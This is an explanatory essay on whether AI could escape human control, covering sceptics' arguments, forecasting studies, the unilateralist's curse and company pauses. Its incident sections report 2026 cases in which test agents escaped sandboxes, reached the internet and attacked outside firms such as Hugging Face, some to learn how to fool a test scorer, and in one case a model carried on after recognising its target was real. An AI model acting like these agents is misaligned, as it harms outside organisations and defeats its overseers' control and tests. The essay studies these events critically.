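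LeCun's remedy is to build AI systems whose objectives limit what they can do. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of each possible plan, score those results against its objectives, and carry out the plan with the best score. Some objectives would be permanent guardrails, such as not hurting people. Unlike a language model, which can act against its training, this system could never choose a plan that scored badly on its guardrails.

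That would be an improvement if someone could write the guardrails correctly. A system that searches through millions of plans for the best score will tend to find plans that score well for reasons its designers didn't think of. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a boat-racing agent that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They say that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is notorious for this sort of failure, but they expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

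The best evidence for the sceptics here comes from Christiano, one of the people most worried about AI. In his November lectures, he argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but he thought two important things were missing. The agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Nobody knows whether more capable agents would differ in either respect.

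### Whether people would stop it in time

Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their confidence in ordinary engineering. They don't think people can rely on making an AI system's values right, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the system doesn't have. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud. They also don't want a person to approve every action, since that person would end up approving whatever the system suggested, as the water minister did. They prefer the many methods in between:

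- giving a system access only to what its task requires
- monitoring it for unusual behaviour and calling in a person when something looks wrong
- making important actions reversible
- installing circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit

In their 2025 guide they wrote that keeping control in this way, without solving alignment, doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

They also expect businesses to catch bad systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ran red lights and stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Similarly, among self-driving car companies, Waymo has the best safety record and has done better than Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which lost its licence.

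This argument works well if a system is as clumsy in tests as in real use, but less well if it can tell the two apart, as models increasingly can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. The people checking a system can look inside it and use other AI systems to help, though they could lose some of these advantages if future models write down less of their reasoning.

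Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that control is not a solved problem. This fits their earlier claim, because a fairly easy problem can remain unsolved if nobody does the work. But the break-in weakens the idea that companies will do the work by default. LeCun calls the 2026 incidents "totally preventable" and says that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Both statements may be true, but together they are an odd basis for having no concerns, because preventable incidents are still dangerous if companies don't prevent them.

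According to the Cyprus Mail, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that AI companies have a strong incentive to prevent their models from causing harm because they would face significant liability for it. This is true of harms that a court can assess afterwards. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and if everyone died, there would be no court to hear the case. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a careless company's eventual failure is little consolation if the company might destroy civilisation in the process. They propose preventing any one company from becoming that powerful.

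In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Aviation shows how safe a dangerous technology can become. But engineers learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and there were always investigators left alive to do so. The comparison supports LeCun if the first serious failures of control are small enough to learn from, as those of 2026 were.

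### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

Donald Trump has called the alarm about AI a hoax, complained of a "sick conspiracy" against the technology, and said that any slowdown would only benefit China. He accuses the people giving the warnings without addressing whether AI could escape control. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, instead treated the Hugging Face attack as real and said OpenAI's management was responsible for it.

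Some scientists are also suspicious of the people who warn about AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), he said that many of the young people raising the alarm at AI companies aren't really engineers, have never built products for real customers, and enjoy feeling virtuous when they resign. LeCun says many people in AI safety have an agenda. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to keep small competitors out.

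Regulatory capture is a real danger, and LeCun runs one of the smaller companies it would hurt. But the charge of bad faith doesn't fit the evidence well. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. They would be unlikely to do that if the warnings were only marketing. Jordan's description doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio either. Sincere people can be wrong, so none of this shows that the danger is large.

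### Two groups of forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor are reluctant to put a number on the risk of catastrophic misalignment, which they call "speculative". They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that we might find out through research. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because measurements can't reveal what governments will decide.

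The distinction is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't justify treating a speculative risk as small in the meantime. For example, 2 per cent was the right number to act on until the astronomers had better measurements.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to get better estimates. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Institute published in July 2023, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. The experts knew about risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for being accurate and for giving reasons that made others more accurate.

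According to *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the organisers hoped that the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would converge, but after months of argument they hadn't in most categories of risk. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026).

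Each group has a plausible reason to doubt the other's estimate. People who already fear extinction are more likely to become experts on it, so the experts' estimate may be too high. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Assuming that things will go on much as before usually works for such questions, but it would make them miss something new. They also cannot be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction.

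The Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) then examined why the two sides failed to agree. The study brought together 22 people from both sides. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After long discussions, neither side had moved much towards the other. The researchers found that the two sides disagreed mainly about the longer term and about how to approach the question, including how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Misunderstanding and different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement.

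The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics therefore saw a danger in AI, but thought the harm would come later or fall short of extinction.

AI researchers as a whole fall between the two groups. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Answers to the survey depended heavily on wording, though. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116, 69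 years later. Answers this sensitive to wording are too imprecise to separate a 3 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one.

### What the record of forecasts settles

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

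Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to a set of advances that did happen, and the superforecasters had given 9.7 per cent. For one of these, an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts had given 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Two companies announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute reported that experts were still underestimating recent progress.

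Averaging forecasts only over events that happened favors anyone who predicts that everything will happen, so the comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks. But the averages are fair evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys made the same kind of mistake. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

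People who expected slow progress in AI capabilities have therefore mostly been wrong, some by a lot. This doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they predicted slow adoption.

Sceptics who are wrong about capability are not necessarily wrong about the danger. If the sceptic who put each of his three chances at 10 per cent now accepts that capable AI is certain to arrive, his estimate of the danger rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The worried person's rises from 22.5 to 25 per cent. They now agree completely about capability, but the worried person's estimate is still 25 times the sceptic's.

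The sceptic should probably revise more than one of his estimates, though. If capable AI arrives in five years instead of fifty, people have much less time to design good sandboxes, agree on standards and learn from small failures. Someone who was confident of catching problems because there would be decades to practise should now be less confident.

### What would change each side's mind

In a September 2026 post about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is led by AI, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is very different from automating the whole research process. People still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and this bottleneck helps them keep control. He would worry about "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI systems build their successors in a closed loop without people, because he thinks it could undermine that control. The chart showed fully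 autonomous work at zero.

He and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, if those people can work in teams and use simple software. They also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't think persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity counts for much, because people often give to charity anyway. If either prediction fails, they will lose one of their reasons for expecting people to keep up with AI.

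LeCun's explanation of the recent incidents would fail if an agent escaped a competently built sandbox to do something nobody had asked for. Andreessen's claim is harder to test. If he means that AI will never be conscious, no behaviour could refute him, but his claim wouldn't make anyone safer even if it were true. If he means that AI will never act against its owners to reach a goal, a single clear case would refute him.

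People who worry about an AI takeover also have to say what would reassure them. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A training method that reliably stopped models from cheating, instead of teaching them to hide it, ought to lower his estimate if outsiders could confirm the result by examining the models. Several years of good behaviour by highly capable agents should also lower it, but by less, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would behave well too. That caution is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to use it to dismiss every piece of good news.

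Participants in the Institute's study of disagreement looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by about one percentage point. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030.

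## How careful actors come to underestimate a real danger

If AI turns out to be as dangerous as some experts fear, the people who took the fatal step may well have been intelligent, informed and sincere. When any member of a group can act alone, one of them can take a step that nearly all the others reject, even if nobody in the group is greedy or vain.

### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the story to illustrate how, when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its value makes the decision for everyone.

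In their model, N actors can each release the same AI system. Releasing it has a true value to the world, which is negative if it would do more harm than good, but nobody knows that value. Each actor's estimate of it is as likely to be too high as too low, and the actors' errors are independent. All of them care only about the common good, so each releases the system if his own estimate is above zero.

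Let the true value be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes wrong only if he overestimates by more than 1, and the probability of that, p, is about 0.16. He holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance that somebody releases the system is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An actor who makes the right decision 84 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of releasing the system by mistake. With five such actors deciding independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 58 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent.

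Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. But the actors here aren't competing with one another. Teams in the race model cut corners because they fear losing, whereas these actors would underestimate the danger even if they were friends.

Better judgement helps less than one might hope. If everyone's errors were half as large, the chance of a release would fall to 11 per cent with five actors, but would still be 37 per cent with 20. As a technology gets cheaper, more people can use it, so the danger from the group can grow even if every member becomes more careful.

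### What pooling can fix

If the five actors compare their estimates and act on the average, their errors partly cancel. The average of five independent errors has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so it is above 1 only about 1.3 per cent of the time. A majority vote would do almost as well, with a 3 per cent chance of a wrong release.

Actors who can't talk to one another can still protect themselves. Someone who favours acting should consider that if he is the only one who does, he has most likely made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious he should be when good and bad initiatives are equally common. If he is the only person able to act, he should go ahead whenever he estimates the initiative's value to be above 0. If there are two such people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, for one above 1. If a release has a true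 value of −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that any of the four goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent. It rarely prevents a good release, because if the true value is +1, at least one of them will still act 94 per cent of the time.

Pooling judgments corrects honest mistakes by people who are willing to be corrected, so it doesn't work on someone who wants the outcome. A successionist who frees an AI system to replace humanity may have predicted the consequences correctly. He values them differently, so other people's estimates give him no reason to change his mind. If he joins the group of five, the chance of a release rises to 100 per cent, whatever the others conclude. He might even take part in their vote and ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on whether to cool the planet, one of which has already decided to go ahead if it loses. A knowing risk-taker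 is also hard to dissuade this way, because he may accept the group's estimate of the danger and still think the rewards to him justify it.

It also needs people who make different mistakes. AI developers read the same papers, train their models in similar ways and sometimes hire the same testers. The table gives the chance of a wrong release when errors are independent, and when half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a shared source.

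| How the decision is made | 5 actors, independent errors | 20 actors, independent errors | 5 actors, half shared | 20 actors, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act alone | 58% | 97% | 41% | 65% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1.3% | under 0.001% | 10% | 8% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because actors are more likely to be right or wrong together, which makes a lone optimist less likely. But they weaken the remedy, pooling estimates, much more. Twenty people who pool their estimates are almost never wrong if their errors are independent, but they are wrong one time in twelve if their errors are half shared, and adding a thousand more people would barely help. So if experts agree that a system is safe, it is worth finding out whether they reached that view separately.

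### When the cautious are wrong

The same arithmetic applies when a good project needs everyone's consent. If the project's true value is +1, each of five actors has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will stop it. A rule that lets anyone veto an AI system would sometimes keep valuable systems from the public, including some that would make other systems safer.

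Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They admit that this seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this admission against them. The principle also seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most of the officials with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret.

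They answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. They also suggest that the scholars of Galileo's time may have been so deferential that a push in the other direction did them good, and that scientists today are much less deferential. In Ellsberg's case, they say, a vote on releasing the Pentagon Papers could include the American public, who might have wanted to know what was in them.

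These answers are reasonable, though the first is only a guess about what a full count of mavericks would show. For loss of control, a better answer is that history is a record of mistakes that people survived. Good results from a hundred rebels can outweigh the harm from one Thomas Austin, because Australia survived and farmers can put up fences, but they couldn't outweigh a mistake that nobody survived. This supports conformity about irreversible steps, but gives an engineer no reason to keep quiet about a faulty test.

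### Who chooses to build

People who start an AI company tend to be those who think its systems are worth building, whereas the model treats the actors as a random sample of reasonable people. Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate the value of building some system, again with a true value of −1 and errors of standard deviation 1. About 159 of them will think it is worth building. If those 159 start a company together, their average estimate will be about +0.5. They could share their views honestly and still all agree, wrongly, that the system is worth building.

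Bostrom and colleagues notice a version of this problem in their own remedy. People who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could carry it out will leave out many opponents.

Real companies are more mixed. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, and some people join because they are worried. But worried people who join usually think they can help, while those who think the work is hopeless or wrong stay away or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. So the companies may select for confidence that people can manage the danger, even where they don't select for the belief that the danger is small. Selection also affects the companies' critics, and may have affected the experts in the forecasting tournament.

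Money can then bias the people who remain. Suppose each of the five actors has a reason to hope the system is safe, and this hope raises every estimate by half a unit. The chance that somebody wrongly releases it rises from 58 to 84 per cent, and the chance that their average is wrong rises from 1.3 to 13 per cent. If the hope raised every estimate by more than 1, the average would be wrong more often than not, and consulting more people with the same hope would make that mistake more likely.

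Hope can affect the result without anybody lying. Staff who get an alarming test result look for a fault in the test, while those who get a reassuring one go home. Suppose a test detects a certain dangerous system 80 per cent of the time. Each time it fails, engineers adjust the system and test it again, and they stop when it passes. If their adjustments never touch the real problem, the chance that it passes within five attempts is

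1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent.

This is the formula for the curse, with five attempts in place of five actors. A single company can bring the curse on itself by giving itself several chances to get the answer it wants to the same question. The pressure to do so is strong when rivals are close and the company is preparing to sell shares, because everyone can see what it loses from a month's delay, while a danger nobody has noticed has done no harm yet.

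### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Another possible explanation is that many AI experts have never studied the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

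Most respondents knew few AI safety terms. For example, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

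The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view. People may also have read about safety because they were already worried. And respondents could know an idea without knowing its name. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

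Field also tested more directly whether warnings change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their answers hardly changed, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 20 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, most sceptics who read the warnings didn't change their minds, which makes it hard to argue that other sceptics would if they heard the arguments.

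A tenth of the people contacted replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to. The safety researchers, at most about ten people, came largely from the fellowship that paid for the study. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole field, but they still illustrate how an expert can take a danger seriously in principle and expect other people to have to deal with it. While 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

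### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Unlike a forecast about 2100, a company's beliefs about a test that has already gone wrong can be checked now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had left off the safeguards used in their public products to measure what the models could do, so they were relying on the tests being sealed to keep the models out of other organisations' systems.

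OpenAI believed that its agents could not reach the internet or, in most cases, one another. It had left one opening, an internal server from which the agents could fetch software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a note for other agents on that server on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, so for nearly eight weeks it wrongly believed that they were cut off from the internet.

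People inside the company had seen signs of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the server as a message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
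- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although other staff had already seen agents using it. Three groups within the company each had part of the evidence but did not pool it, and the people who most needed all of it had the least. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

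OpenAI had also misjudged the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some searched more and more widely for a way to pass.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response from the investigation, and allowed the company to redact non-public information. So most of what is known about the company's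 judgement comes from the company itself. Its account is still credible on this point, because OpenAI had little to gain by falsely claiming to have ignored warnings.

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and removed the shared server from that research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved. It has since promised stronger isolation, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, alignment checks throughout a model's development and a central process for handling incidents. It found that models can be over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI already had protections that would have helped a great deal, but it had left them off because it trusted that the test environment was sealed.

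### A mistake that two companies shared

An outside firm, Irregular, ran the environment for Anthropic's test, and both companies believed it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between them had left access open, so the models didn't have to break out to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic began to look for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own, and had found three by the next day. Models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed.

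The error lasted about three months but took only about a day to find. Representative Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Occasional spot checks might well have missed them, because they occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. The reviewer could have found nothing and become more confident that the test was sealed.

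Anthropic also passed its mistake on to the models by telling them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they mostly treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise. A model that avoids harming real people is a second line of defence if the first fails, but here both relied on the same false belief, as with the shared errors in the table. The second defence was weak in any case, because one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another stopped when it realised this, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

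Meta used the same testing firm. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had inadvertently given a model internet access. Meta confirmed the breach after the news site The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026), and was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague", and the passages quoted in the press don't include how long the access had been open or what Meta changed. If two companies had compared notes before the summer, each sure that its tests were sealed, each would have had its confidence confirmed by another customer of the same firm.

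Sharing information between developers did work once one of them had bad news to report. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic also promised to check its outside testers more rigorously and to monitor test records continuously.

Anthropic also misjudged the cause at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and was cautiously optimistic that better controls and further work on alignment would overcome the risk. It later took a graver view, writing that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including one that is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another Anthropic post,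 distinguishes these cases from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the same kind of model took unauthorised actions that proper sealing would not have prevented, because the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

### Carelessness is not intent

The incidents are poor evidence that these companies let their systems loose on purpose or didn't care whether they got out. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and all three companies were embarrassed and drew attention from Congress. Anthropic searched for its own failures and published them before the victims had noticed anything. People who wanted an AI system to escape would have had no reason to report it, and they would have had easier ways to let it out than a faulty test.

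The agents' behaviour doesn't show an intention to escape human control either. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it and pass the test. That is a serious kind of misalignment, and it would be dangerous in a more capable system.

A developer who sincerely believes that a test is sealed falls somewhere on the scale of intent between the founder who never checked and the tester who checked and was wrong. Anthropic was closer to the founder, since by its own account it could have verified the internet connection before the tests began. OpenAI is harder to place because its staff learned different things at different times, and a company's staff can together know enough to prevent an accident even if no one person does. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents were misusing the server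 and let the test continue. That would be reckless only if they understood how much harm could follow and disregarded it, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that they did.

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people with no stake in the companies' success were surprised too. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three independent investigators called the incident a major warning shot. If someone who studies AI risk for a living did not expect it, the companies' engineers had some excuse for not expecting it either.

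Developers will have less excuse next time if they fail to check that a test is sealed off. Before the summer of 2026, a developer could skip that check because it had never thought of the test as dangerous, but developers have now read about what happened to three of their competitors. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a 2026 letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

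## Whether restraint is possible, and who may decide for everyone

Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may still see no point in restraint. Successionists, some supporters of handover and many of the people racing to build superintelligence think uncontrolled AI will come whatever anyone does. If they are right, careful people can at most affect who builds it and when. But if restraint could work, this belief does harm, because people who hold it won't attempt restraint.

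Alexandr Wang of Meta urged the industry to stop assuming that somebody will build superintelligence and that people can only choose how safely to do it, according to Common Dreams. He did so in the same November post in which he opposed handover.

### The argument that nobody can stop it

The argument usually goes like this:

1. No authority governs the whole world, so nobody can order every company and government to stop.
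2. Powerful AI brings wealth and military strength, and AI that doesn't wait for human approval brings more, because people are slow.
3. So anyone who holds back will lose ground to someone who doesn't.
4. So somebody will eventually build AI that nobody controls.

Each group then draws its own conclusion. A successionist says we should welcome the result, a supporter of handover says we should plan for it, and a racing developer says he should build powerful AI first. The developer's conclusion doesn't follow, because if AI will escape control whoever builds it, a careful company gains nothing by building it first. He needs the weaker claim that somebody will build powerful AI, but that whether people can control it depends on who does.

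The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to. In 1987, without any world government, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production almost stopped. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. AI may be closer to the second case, since manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. Still, the two cases differ in how much cheats could gain and how easily others could catch them, and people can change both.

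"Likely" is also different from "unavoidable". Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds an AI that permanently escapes control. The chance of it happening within 50 years is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent,

and it approaches certainty as the years go by. This is a good argument for inevitability, because it needs only time and not a race. However, it assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If safety research and better enforcement reduced it by a tenth every year, the chance of it ever happening would be about 40 per cent, even over an unlimited future. These numbers are invented, but they show that delay can prevent a disaster instead of just postponing it, provided people use the time to make later years safer.

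An unavoidable outcome can still be bad, so a successionist who has shown that replacement is coming still has to show that it would be good. A murderer can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually, and a person who hastens replacement is likewise responsible for the years he takes away.

The belief may also help make itself true. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who described a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She had told a reporter that some of them want an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own. Ten companies that would each stop if the others did will all continue if each expects the others to. An observer could easily conclude that nothing could have stopped them, even though they all wanted to stop.

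### What single companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in February fits the argument for inevitability. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

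But OpenAI did pause frontier training in August and move resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them got onto the internet.

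The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

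The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This keeps the model away from customers but offers less protection against an escape from the laboratory, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing when they did so.

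On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

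Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that even a short delay prevents the tightest version of this loop and gives researchers time to study the new model.

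Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this 14-day wait is. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei also wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, six of which would total 360 to 540 days.

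These totals are upper limits, because a company could keep doing research with its older models while it waited. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, the law might provide about a year of that time, while Anthropic's own promise would provide less than three months.

The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* also points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models while they called for pacing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month when pretraining of the next model should have begun. However, The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

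So a company can hold back for days or weeks at some disadvantage to itself. None of these pauses shows what it would do if a rival pulled clearly ahead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a weak replacement for the old pledge, because outsiders can check Anthropic's safeguards more easily than its leaders' beliefs.

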